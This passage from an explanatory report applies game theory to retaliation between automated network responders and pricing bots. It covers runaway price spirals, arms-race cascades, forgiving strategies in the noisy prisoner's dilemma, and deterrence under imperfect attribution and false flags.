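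Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the two sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so both prices rose by almost 27% a day. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

Profnath's rule looks harmless because it only undercut a competitor by a fraction of a percent. Eisen thought bordeebook's rule made sense too. He suspected that the seller didn't own the book and had to charge enough to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. Neither rule would have raised prices against a rival with a fixed price. Someone approving either program alone would have had little reason to object, except that, as Eisen noted, neither checked whether its prices were reasonable.

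On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) attributes the drop to profnath noticing the price. If the spiral began at about these prices and grew at the same rate throughout, it had been running for around 51 days. Cutting the price did not change the multipliers, so the same climb could have begun again if both programs were left as they were.

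The case is good evidence that simple rules can produce a runaway spiral, because Eisen could check the predicted prices against the real ones. It is weaker evidence about how retaliation ends, because the sellers weren't trying to hurt each other, the price had no physical limit, and its rise cost them little. A responder that floods a network would run into limits much sooner.

### How rare aggressors can unravel restraint

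All these calculations assume that the other side's behaviour is known, but a firm often can't tell whether its opponent would attack whatever the firm does. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that even a tiny chance of facing such an opponent can make everyone arm.

The payoffs are the same as for the hawks and doves in their 2012 paper. Arming costs a player c, which only that player knows, and brings µ if the other side is unarmed. A player who stays unarmed when the other side arms loses d. Players whose cost is below µ are committed aggressors, who arm whatever the other side does. The two models differ in how reluctant players can be. In the earlier worked example, 40% of players had costs so high that they would never attack, and the cascade stopped with a third of players as hawks. In the 2004 model, even the most reluctant player would arm if certain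 that the other side would.

Suppose players' costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 10, µ is 0.1 and d is 12. Committed aggressors make up 1% of players. A 1% chance of meeting one makes arming worthwhile for anyone whose cost is below about 0.22, so 2.2% of players arm. A 2.2% chance of meeting an armed player makes arming worthwhile at costs up to 0.36, so the share rises to 3.6%. Each step adds more than the one before, and by the eighteenth step everyone arms. These are steps in the players' reasoning, so all of this can happen before anyone has bought a weapon. No player ends up better off than if both had held back.

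Arming spreads to every player because each additional percentage point of armed players leads about 1.19 percentage points more to arm. The general requirement, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, is that F(c) × d is at least c for every cost c, where F(c) is the share of players with a cost of c or less. When this condition holds, the only equilibrium is for everyone to arm, however rare committed aggressors are.

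Restraint can survive if few players have low costs. Suppose F(c) is (c/10)², which puts most players near the top of the range, and µ is 1, so that committed aggressors make up 1% of players, as in the previous example. The cascade they start stops when about 1.3% of players are armed, although universal arming is still possible if everyone expects it. It stops because fewer players than in the previous example are almost as ready to arm as the committed aggressors, much as a gap in the thresholds stopped the cascade among the ten firms.

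The cascade requires each side to be uncertain about the other's cost. If everyone knows one player's cost, and it isn't close to that of a committed aggressor, there is an equilibrium in which that player and most possible opponents hold back. This suggests that a firm with an automated responder might calm its rivals by letting them verify its settings, provided those settings are restrained.

Talk can also stop the cascade, even though nobody can enforce a promise and every player has a reason to sound peaceful, since each wants the other to stay unarmed. Players whose costs of arming are fairly low, just above those of the most aggressive, care most about doing the same as the other side. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, these players send a hawkish message, and all the others, including the committed aggressors, send a dovish one. Two players who exchange dovish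 messages can then rule out that the other has a fairly low cost, and the cascade stops at this gap in the range of costs. If committed aggressors are rare enough, almost nobody arms. The result holds only if the players' doubts are about each other's motives, though, and Baliga and Sjöström say that talk can't solve the problem of an unreliable warning system.

### Which equilibrium slight uncertainty selects

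Players may also be slightly unsure of the payoffs. In a global game, the payoffs are random and each player sees them with a small private error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proved that in games with two players and two actions, only one reasonable way to play remains as the errors become very small.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the result with an investment decision, which translates easily to retaliation. Suppose striking back is always worth 0. Restraint is worth v if the other firm is also restrained and v − 1 if it strikes. If both firms knew v exactly, any value between 0 and 1 would allow two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual attack.

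Now suppose each firm sees only its own estimate of v. A firm with an estimate below 0 strikes, since it expects restraint to lose money whatever the other firm does. A firm with an estimate just above 0 thinks there is nearly an even chance that the other's estimate is below 0. Restraint is then worth about −½ to it, so it strikes too. The same reasoning applies to a firm with a slightly higher estimate, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning works downwards from 1, since restraint is always profitable above that level. The two chains of reasoning meet at one half, so firms with estimates above one half hold back and the others strike.

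At the meeting point, a firm thinks the other is equally likely to strike or hold back. When errors are small, each player therefore picks the action with the higher expected payoff at those even odds, which game theorists call the risk-dominant action. The players hold back if the tipping point is above one half and attack if it is below. Harrow and Tindall, with a tipping point of 0.4, would both arm. The stag hunt with payoffs of 3, 0, 2 and 1 has a tipping point of exactly one half.

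Attacking can make sense even when restraint would be better for everyone, because neither side can be sure the other will hold back. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) illustrates this with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts the same bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both gain by accepting, but you would need to be more than 90% sure the stranger will accept too. The paper also cites experiments in which people often failed to reach the equilibrium that was better for everyone.

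With many players, the tipping point alone isn't enough to predict whether they will attack. In the version Morris and Shin describe, each player should act as if every share of attackers were equally likely. Suppose a firm that attacks loses 2 if fewer than 60% of firms attack and gains 4 if more do. Although the tipping point is as high as 60%, firms would attack, because the average gain is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 4 = 0.4. Van Damme and Carlsson found that different theories of how players choose between equilibria agree for two players but generally disagree for larger groups, so predictions about a whole industry are less certain than predictions about two firms.

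Public information can undo the result. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list the objection that prices and other public signals may help players coordinate, which brings back several equilibria. An incident report that every firm reads could have this effect among automated responders. They also ask what the private signals are in real life. If nobody can identify them, it is hard to argue about how precise they are. The coin-flip test is therefore better as a warning than as a forecast. If a group's restraint fails the test, it depends on the firms' confidence in one another.

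### What can be measured and what must be guessed

A firm can measure its own responder well. The responder's settings show the base level, the limit and the intended slope, and engineers can confirm these by sending it traffic at several levels in a test bed. The tests should include high levels, since the slope may change as traffic grows.

The opponent's slope is harder to find, but past exchanges may reveal it. Eisen calculated bordeebook's multiplier to seven digits from public prices alone. Such a measurement holds only until the opponent changes its settings. If there is no record, the firm can plan for the worst plausible case. For example, if the most aggressive system on the market has a slope of 2, the firm can keep its own slope below 0.5 so that the two multiply to less than 1.

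Payoffs are partly guesswork. Harrow can estimate what an outage or a lawsuit would cost it, but not how much Tindall values a lost partnership. If Harrow's own loss of 2 and gain of 3 could each be off by 1, its tipping point could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The share of aggressive firms is also uncertain, because firms seldom publish how their responders work. Granovetter points out that when people hide what they have done, others may not act even though enough people have already acted to prompt them. A leak about how many firms strike back could therefore start a cascade without any new attack.

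Thresholds are hard to measure before people act on them, and Granovetter stresses that the same person's threshold may differ from one situation to the next. One workaround is to infer thresholds from the order in which people acted and then predict those of similar people. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who used records of when women in 18 Korean villages took up family planning to predict adoption in five others. The predictions were far better than those of ordinary statistical methods when personal characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less. Some of those characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices, so the test probably overstates the method's accuracy.

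The hardest number to estimate is how many players are almost committed to aggression, and it can determine whether restraint survives. Surveys are little help with such small groups. If 1% of firms would strike back whatever the others did, a random sample of 50 firms would have about a 60% chance of including none of them.

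## Allowing for mistaken signals in retaliation rules

The calculations so far assume that each side knows what the other did. In practice, detectors raise false alarms and systems do things their owners never intended. Both happened when Harrow's faulty backup job sent traffic Harrow didn't intend and Tindall mistook it for an attack. A retaliation rule should discourage real attacks without turning every mistake into a feud. Most research on how to do this uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet repeatedly.

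### How the threat of retaliation keeps the peace

In this research, players who hold back "cooperate" and players who attack "defect". As in the single game described earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

A player who would defect in a single round may cooperate in a repeated game, because the other side can retaliate in later rounds. The best-known rule for retaliating is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. Suppose a player facing tit-for-tat defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 2 in that round but loses 3 in the next, when tit-for-tat copies the defection. Cooperating throughout is therefore at least as good as defecting once if the chance of another round is two thirds or more. *Picking strategies in games of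 cooperation* gives the average length of a game as 1 divided by the chance that it ends after each round, so these games last at least three rounds on average.

Tit-for-tat became famous around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play this game against each other. It won both of his tournaments. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the second tournament 25,000 times using the surviving code of all 63 entries, and tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs. But Axelrod's game had no errors, and tit-for-tat handles errors badly.

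### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating when, in round 2, one of A's moves comes out wrong.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

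The players keep taking turns defecting, averaging 2.5 each per round, until there is another mistake. If that mistake makes the player who was about to retaliate cooperate instead, both go back to cooperating. If it makes the other player defect as well, both keep defecting and get 1 each per round, until another mistake puts them back to taking turns.

In the long run, these two players spend half their time taking turns defecting, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting. The three phases last equally long on average. Every second phase is one of taking turns, so this takes up half the time, and the other two phases are equally likely to follow it, so each takes up a quarter. The players therefore cooperate in half of their moves, and their average payoff is ¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25, the same as if they had each tossed a coin for every move.

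The size of the error rate makes no difference to this result, only to how soon it arrives. If each move comes out wrong with probability e, the share of cooperative moves in round n is

½ + ½(1 − 2e)ⁿ

Under tit-for-tat with a 1% error rate, cooperation falls to 75% after 34 rounds and 57% after 100. At 0.1%, the fall to 75% takes about 346 rounds. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) likewise found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

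The figure of one half may be too optimistic for automated responders, because it assumes that a player is as likely to hold back by mistake as to attack by mistake. If the mistakes are instead false alarms in a share f of peaceful rounds and missed attacks in a share m of hostile ones, two tit-for-tat players eventually cooperate in a share m / (m + f) of rounds. With 1% false alarms and 0.25% missed attacks, they cooperate 20% of the time. If the detectors never miss an attack, the players eventually attack each other in every round, because only a missed attack can stop the retaliation. A vendor that reduces missed attacks without reducing false alarms could therefore make two such responders more hostile to each other.

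A player could escape the feud by never retaliating. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) compares rules that depend only on the previous round and finds that, when errors are rare, the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. But an opponent does best by always defecting against a player who always cooperates, so a usable rule has to recover from mistakes and still punish attacks.

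### Three rules that recover

Researchers have concentrated on three such rules. A programmer could write each in a few lines, and all of them begin by cooperating.

- Generous tit-for-tat: If the other side cooperated last round, cooperate. If it defected, cooperate with probability g and defect otherwise.
- Contrite tit-for-tat: Both sides start in good standing. A side loses its good standing if it defects when this rule called for cooperation, and regains it by cooperating once. Defect if your own side is in good standing and the other isn't. Otherwise cooperate.
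- Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov: If your last payoff was 5 or 3, repeat your last move. If it was 1 or 0, switch. With these payoffs, that means cooperating whenever both sides made the same move last round.

When A defects by mistake under generous tit-for-tat, each defection has a chance g of being forgiven. If g is one third, one mistake leads to two further defections on average. Under contrite tit-for-tat, A does not answer B's single retaliation, because A's own mistake provoked it, and both cooperate in the round after. Under win-stay lose-shift, A has just received 5 and repeats its defection, while B has received 0 and switches to defecting. Both then receive 1, so both switch back to cooperating.

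The table shows how well each rule does against a copy of itself when errors change 1% of moves. The last column gives each rule's payoff, without errors, against a player who always defects.

| Rule | Cooperation with its copy | Average payoff with its copy | Average payoff against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = ⅓ | 97% | 2.97 | 0.67 |
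| Contrite tit-for-tat | 98% | 2.98 | 1.00 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 97% | 2.95 | 0.50 |

Contrite tit-for-tat looks best, but it needs more information than the others. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that it depends on public information about each side's standing. If B wrongly believes A attacked and retaliates, A has no reason to be contrite. A considers the retaliation unjustified and hits back a round later, and the two keep taking turns retaliating, as tit-for-tat players would. Contrition would have ended the exchange between Harrow and Tindall only if Harrow's responder had known about the backup job.

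A player who always defects against win-stay lose-shift alternately gets 5 and 1, an average of 3, the same as for cooperating. If there is any chance that the game will end after each round, defecting yields slightly more because the 5 comes first. With these payoffs, the rule is very good at restoring cooperation with copies of itself but doesn't deter other players from defecting.

### How much forgiveness is safe

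Forgiveness has a limit because an opponent can take advantage of it. Call the four payoffs T for attacking alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being attacked while cooperating (here 5, 3, 1 and 0). The greatest safe value of g is the smaller of

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P)

The first expression comes from considering an opponent that defects once. It gains T − R now and, with probability 1 − g, loses R − S in the next round. It has no net gain as long as 2 is no more than 3(1 − g), so g can be at most one third. The second expression comes from considering an opponent that always defects. It gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4g, which is no more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation as long as g is at most one half. Both conditions must hold, so the limit on g is one third.

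If a player forgives exactly one third of attacks, an opponent does equally well by attacking or cooperating, so a designer should set the forgiveness rate somewhat below that. A lower rate reduces cooperation only slightly. At a 1% error rate, two players who forgive a quarter of attacks still cooperate 96% of the time, and two who forgive a tenth cooperate 92% of the time. Molander also concluded that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing a player to exploitation.

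That conclusion depends on the payoffs and on how long the relationship will last. If the payoff for attacking alone were 5.7 instead of 5, the limit would fall to 10%. If the original game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, the limit would be about 26%, because the attacker might escape punishment. A firm that overestimates what a rival stands to lose may therefore forgive too much.

Forgiveness should also be hard to predict. Tit-for-two-tats forgives predictably, retaliating only after two defections in a row. An opponent that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points a round, more than it could get by always cooperating. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by forgiving at random.

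Another approach is to forgive attacks only while errors could explain how often they occur. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) proposes a rule that counts how often the other side defected after the player cooperated. The player keeps cooperating unless this count is at least two standard deviations above the number expected from errors alone. At a 1% error rate, the rule would forgive up to 7 defections in 400 rounds and up to 119 in 10,000. As the game goes on, the share of attacks that an opponent can disguise as errors shrinks towards zero. Hutter tested the rule against 239 others at error rates from 0% to 10%, and it did better than generous and contrite tit-for-tat, particularly when errors were common.

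But the rule has to know or estimate the error rate, and it treats every attack as equally harmful. An opponent could still make 19 more attacks in 10,000 rounds than errors would explain. That hardly matters when each attack takes away a few points, but it would matter a great deal if one attack could shut down a hospital.

### Why the rules win some contests and lose others

How well a rule does depends on its opponents, so different rules have won the published contests. In 1992, the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of randomly generated rules, each of which cooperated with a probability that depended only on the opponent's last move. Successful rules became more common over time. According to the philosopher Patrick Grim, the eventual winner was generous tit-for-tat rather than tit-for-tat.

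A year later, in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund ran longer simulations with mutation and selection, and reported that win-stay lose-shift did unexpectedly well. It can succeed partly because it exploits players who never retaliate. If it defects against one of them by accident, it gets 5 points and keeps defecting. Generous tit-for-tat goes on cooperating with such players, so they can become common, which then allows constant defectors to spread.

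Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, came to a different view of win-stay lose-shift. They tested generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift against the 63 entries from Axelrod's second tournament, with errors in 1% of moves. The first two did well and win-stay lose-shift did badly. Generosity was highly effective against players who hadn't adapted to errors, and contrition was even better against players who had. The poor result for win-stay lose-shift fits its payoff of 0.5 against constant defection, since several tournament entries defected most of the time.

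Knight and colleagues also added a 1% error rate to their rerun. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost first place. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, slightly less than average, while tit-for-tat cooperated 70% of the time. It would be risky for a designer to choose a slightly more aggressive rule on this basis because, as Knight and colleagues point out, the people who wrote these programs in the 1980s didn't know there would be errors. Many would probably have made their programs more forgiving if they had.

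How a rule plays against its own copies also has little effect on its tournament score, because each entry meets its copy in only a small share of its matches. Hutter argues that play between copies matters much more when one owner runs many copies or other players imitate a successful rule. Different buyers can also end up with the same responder, as Harrow and Tindall did, so a vendor should test each product against itself first. The Axelrod library, a free software package with more than 200 of these rules, lets users run such matches with an error rate they choose.

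In most of these contests, both players move at once, whereas automated responders usually take turns. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) compared 26 simple rules in turn-based games of 100 rounds with a 5% error rate. The successful rule, Forgiver, retaliates once and then tries to cooperate again, even if the opponent has defected a second time. This rule would be easy to build into a responder, but an opponent could exploit it after learning that only the first attack draws a response.

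### Price wars without a cheater

Sometimes a group has to punish even when everyone knows nobody has done anything wrong. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed this for a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price could mean that a firm has secretly produced more than its share or that customers are buying less.

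In their model, the firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all produce at the higher, competitive level for a fixed period and then return to restricted output. Each firm restricts its output because overproducing makes a price war more likely. Since no firm cheats in equilibrium, only weak demand sets off price wars, and every firm knows this.

The firms punish anyway because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices on the grounds that nobody had cheated. And during a price war, no firm can gain by cutting its own output while the others produce at the competitive level.

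Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then have about one price war a year and spend 20% of their time in price wars. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, a market that Green and Porter think may have worked this way.

The length of the punishment affects the incentive to cheat. Suppose a firm earns 10 in a normal week and 4 in a price-war week, so its long-run average is 8.8. A ten-week price war costs it 10 × (8.8 − 4) = 48 compared with that average. If cheating brings in 1 extra a week, it is unprofitable if it raises the weekly chance of a price war by at least 2.1 percentage points. If price wars lasted only five weeks, that threshold would be about 3.8 points. Shorter punishments therefore reduce the damage done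 by false alarms but require better detection.

The model implies that an investigator who sees regular bursts of hostility between automated systems shouldn't assume that someone started each one on purpose, or that the arrangement has broken down. It also implies that a punishment of fixed length can't trigger further punishment, because the firms ignore prices while it lasts. Under tit-for-tat, by contrast, each retaliation counts as a new offence. However, Green and Porter's firms all see the same price and agree on when a price war starts and ends, while two responders with separate detectors may see different signals and disagree about when to retaliate and when to stop.

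### What speed and size do to errors

An error rate that is harmless at human speed can be dangerous at machine speed. If two officials each make one decision a day and get 1% of them wrong, their first error comes after about 50 days on average. With the same error rate, two responders that each act every two seconds make their first error after about 100 seconds on average, and each makes about 18 errors an hour. To average one error every 100 days, as each official does, a responder would need an error rate of about one in 4.3 million.

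Forgiveness keeps the share of hostile moves low at any speed, but their number still rises with speed. Two generous tit-for-tat responders that cooperate 97% of the time would still each make about 52 hostile moves an hour. If each hostile move brings a complaint or a short outage, the average payoff per move is the wrong measure. Speed helps deterrence because an attacker can be almost certain that there will be another round, but it doesn't make a false alarm any less likely.

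Large responses make errors worse. Under all the rules above, a responder answers an attack with one of the same size. Suppose instead that it forgives a third of attacks and answers the rest at one and a half times their size. Its average reaction slope is then ⅔ × 1.5 = 1, so the hostility caused by an error doesn't shrink on average.

Most feuds between two such responders would be short, because each response has a one in three chance of being forgiven. But about one in 58 would reach a tenth response, 58 times the size of the original error. With 36 errors an hour between the two systems, that would happen about 15 times a day, ignoring any overlap between feuds. Roughly every four days, a feud would grow in 40 seconds to a twentieth response more than 3,000 times the size of the original error. An engineer who watched the two systems for an hour would probably see only a few brief exchanges.

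## Allowing for doubt about who attacked

A retaliation rule that never raises a false alarm can still hit the wrong party. An attacker on a network can route its traffic through other people's machines, so the victim often has several suspects and evidence that only partly distinguishes between them. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) show that this doubt is enough to give each attacker more reason to attack when others become more aggressive, even if it neither gains nor loses directly from what they do.

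### Several suspects and one defender

In their model, several possible attackers face one defender. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to strike, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal and decides whom to hit, if anyone. The signal stands for all the defender's evidence about the event, such as the location of the servers and the style of the code.

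The signal can mislead in three ways: false alarms, missed attacks and misattribution. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the intruders were testers hired by the party's Michigan branch. For more than a year, Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage for centrifuge failures caused by the Stuxnet worm. In 1998 the US Defense Department at first blamed Iraq for break-ins by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

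An attack causes the defender a loss of K. Retaliating against the guilty party recovers part of that loss, an amount y. Retaliating against an innocent party yields y − 1, which is a loss because y is below 1. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability p, its expected gain from retaliating against that suspect is y − (1 − p). The defender therefore retaliates when p is above a confidence threshold of 1 − y.

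An attacker gains x from an attack and loses 1 if the defender hits it. The defender might hit it by mistake even if it held back, so its decision depends on how much attacking raises the risk of being hit. If attacking raises that risk from 10% to 50%, it is worthwhile whenever x is above 0.4. Each side knows its own x or y but not the other's.

### How one attacker's aggression shelters another

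Suppose Harrow, the payments firm, has two rivals that might attack it, Marlow and Pike. Its evidence points to the actual attacker 70% of the time, and it retaliates only when it is at least 60% sure who attacked. Harrow detects every attack and has no false alarms.

If each rival attacks 10 times a year, the evidence points to Pike after 7 of Pike's attacks and 3 of Marlow's. Evidence against Pike is then right 70% of the time, so Harrow acts on it. If Marlow triples its attacks to 30, the evidence points to Pike after 7 of Pike's attacks and 9 of Marlow's. It is then right in only 7 cases out of 16, or about 44%, so Harrow stops retaliating against Pike, even though neither Harrow's forensics nor Pike's behaviour has changed.

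This can happen without Marlow tripling its attacks. When Marlow makes 16 attacks a year to Pike's 10, the evidence against Pike is already just below 60% reliable.

Pike used to expect retaliation after 70% of its attacks and now expects none, so attacks that weren't worth the risk before become worthwhile. Marlow's 20 extra attacks let Pike make nine more a year, for a total of 19, before the evidence against it is 60% reliable again.

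In the general model, a rise in one attacker's aggressiveness never makes any other attacker strike less often. Naturally aggressive attackers draw more suspicion and have to be more selective about when to strike, while quieter ones can hide behind them, which narrows the gap between the two. A defender that watches only its most aggressive rivals therefore gives the rest an opening. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky warns that reflexively retaliating against Russia and China "gives North Korea and Iran impunity to engage in cyberattacks".

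### Why there is only one equilibrium

Unlike the stag hunt, this model always has exactly one equilibrium, because suspicion depends on how often the attackers strike relative to each other. If Marlow and Pike both double their attacks from 10 to 20, the evidence against each is still 70% reliable, and Harrow retaliates as before. If there were also false alarms, Marlow and Pike would do worse by doubling their attacks, because a larger share of the alerts would be real.

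The proof that there is only one equilibrium uses the same idea. If there were a second equilibrium with more attacks, the attacker whose attacks rose by the largest proportion would be at least as suspect after every signal as in the first. It would therefore face at least as much retaliation and have no reason to attack more.

The earlier example of the overstretched regulator is different because firms that turn aggressive together do lower each other's risk, which can create a tipping point. An analyst who finds aggression spreading through a group should therefore ask whether the attackers are using up the defender's capacity or spreading its suspicion over more suspects. If they are only spreading its suspicion, a tiny change won't push the group from peace into general conflict, and deterring one attacker makes the others more cautious too.

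### Which improvements in evidence help

Better attribution sounds as if it must strengthen deterrence, but Baliga and colleagues show that this depends on which errors it removes.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | never rise |
| More attacks detected, with the culprit always clear | never rise |
| More attacks detected, with culprits as easy to identify as before | never rise |
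| Attacks that were detected but too unclear to punish now go undetected | never rise |
| More attacks detected, but with culprits who are hard to identify | can rise |
| Sharper evidence about attacks that already drew retaliation | can rise |

Missing some attacks can help, because detecting them would make the evidence against somebody else less reliable. If Harrow's detector had missed the nine attacks by Marlow that looked like Pike's, every alert pointing to Pike would have been right.

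One of the paper's invented examples shows how better detection can backfire. Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is conclusive, and evidence against Israel is 76% reliable. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

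Iran then learns to detect Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these look like Saudi attacks. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is now only 38% reliable, so Iran stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia starts to attack at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look like Israeli ones, which cuts the reliability of the evidence against Israel to 62%. Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well, and Israel also starts to attack whenever it can.

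Better evidence can lead to more attacks even when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. An attack from a North Korean server without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, because a real attack might have contained it. In the paper's example, the chance that such an alert is genuine drops from 50% to 40% if North Korea's behaviour stays the same. The United States becomes less willing to retaliate after these alerts, and North Korea goes from attacking at a quarter of its opportunities to attacking at a third.

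These results hold only if attackers know roughly how good the defender's evidence is. An improvement they never find out about can only help the defender. A firm that buys a better detector may therefore benefit from keeping quiet about it, unless the detector is the kind that strengthens deterrence.

### Who gets impersonated

In a false-flag attack, the attacker makes its work look like somebody else's. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a prime suspect in such cases because it had hacked Sony Pictures.

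An attacker can hide better by imitating an aggressive rival than a quiet one. Suppose Pike learns to imitate Marlow so well that 90% of its attacks point to Marlow. If Marlow attacks 30 times a year and Pike 10 times, the evidence points to Marlow 30 times and is right in 21 of those cases, or 70%. Harrow therefore hits Marlow every time, including nine times for Pike's attacks. If Marlow attacked only 10 times, Pike would be behind 56% of the evidence against Marlow, and Harrow would be close to striking Pike whenever the evidence pointed to Marlow.

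Baliga and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, attackers choose to imitate parties that are more aggressive and easier to mimic. Less obviously, attackers also prefer to imitate parties whose own attacks are easier to detect and identify. When such a party attacks, the evidence nearly always points to it. Evidence against it therefore usually means that it did attack, so an impostor draws little suspicion.

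Imitation also gives the imitated party an excuse. Baliga and colleagues think fear of false flags is a key reason the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks that seem to come from China. Similarly, an outsider who wanted to start a fight between a firm and one of its partners would pose as the partner with the most recognisable traffic and the worst record.

### What to commit to in advance

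After an attack, a defender deciding whether to retaliate weighs the benefit of hitting the culprit against the risk of hitting someone else, without considering the effect on future attackers. If it can commit to a policy beforehand, through standing orders or perhaps software, it can take that effect into account. In the model, every attacker then attacks less often, or at least no more often.

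A defender that commits to a policy in advance may do best to retaliate more after strong evidence of an attack but less after weak evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a single attacker has an opportunity in half of all periods. Strong evidence turns up after half of its attacks and after a sixth of the periods without one. Weak evidence turns up a third of the time, whether or not there was an attack. Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either kind of evidence, and the attacker strikes at every opportunity. The best commitment, which halves the number of attacks, is to retaliate three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence.

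In this example, retaliating after weak evidence does not deter attacks, because weak evidence is equally likely whether or not the attacker strikes. As real attacks become rarer, a larger share of the remaining alerts are false.

Under the committed policy, the defender would strike about 188 times over 1,000 periods instead of 333, and about 94 strikes instead of 125 would punish an attack that never happened. But the share of strikes that are mistaken would rise from 37.5% to 50%, so an auditor who checked only that share would prefer the other policy, which has more attacks and more mistaken strikes.

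In a 2019 policy essay, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, the three economists recommend that the United States commit to retaliating harder after clearly attributable attacks and less hard after ambiguous ones. They also recommend concentrating on the adversaries that are easiest to deter, meaning those whose attacks are easy to attribute and who respond most to the threat of retaliation, even if others are more aggressive. A special threat would do little to stop a rival that would attack regardless. Deterring a wavering rival also makes the others' attacks easier to attribute, because fewer plausible suspects remain.

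In the model, adding a more damaging means of retaliation never increases attacks, but adding a milder one can, because an unsure defender will be tempted to use it instead of the stronger one. Favoring stronger retaliation for this reason is risky with automated responders, because the model stops after the first retaliation. It leaves out the exchange that follows, in which a larger response means a higher reaction slope. If the target of the retaliation can hit back, a milder option may be worth some loss of deterrence.

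### Announcing one's strength

Attackers also have to guess how much damage a defender can do. Revealing a cyberweapon tends to ruin it, because the target can then fix the flaw it exploits, so defenders mostly make claims that nobody can check. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) ask whether such claims can deter attackers. Their model has one attacker and one defender, which is either strong or weak and can claim to be either.

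Defenders can't always be honest in equilibrium, because if the attacker believed every claim, one type of defender would gain by lying. But claims can be partly informative if strong defenders always claim to be strong and weak ones sometimes do too. An earlier version of the paper, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), gives two numerical examples. In one, the claims reduce the chance of an attack from 77% to 72%. In the other, they raise it from 26% to 73%, but the defender is still slightly better off, with an average payoff of −0.249 instead of −0.260.

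A defender can gain from being attacked more often because fewer of its retaliations then hit an innocent party, and because the extra attacks come mostly when it is strong and gains most from retaliating. The gain in the example is tiny, and the same payoffs allow several equilibria, so the example shows only that this can happen.

The formulas also imply that advertising a fierce responder can invite more attacks. In the example where attacks fall overall, the attacker still strikes 87% of the time after the defender claims to be strong, compared with 41% after it admits to being weak. A defender that has claimed strength retaliates whatever its detector shows, so the attacker has little reason to hold back when it would be hit anyway. A reputation for strength therefore deters attacks only if the other side can stay safe by holding back.

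Defenders can also send signals that require them to give something up. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) finds that some of these work only if the defender can commit beforehand to when it will send them.

### Setting the threshold in a responder

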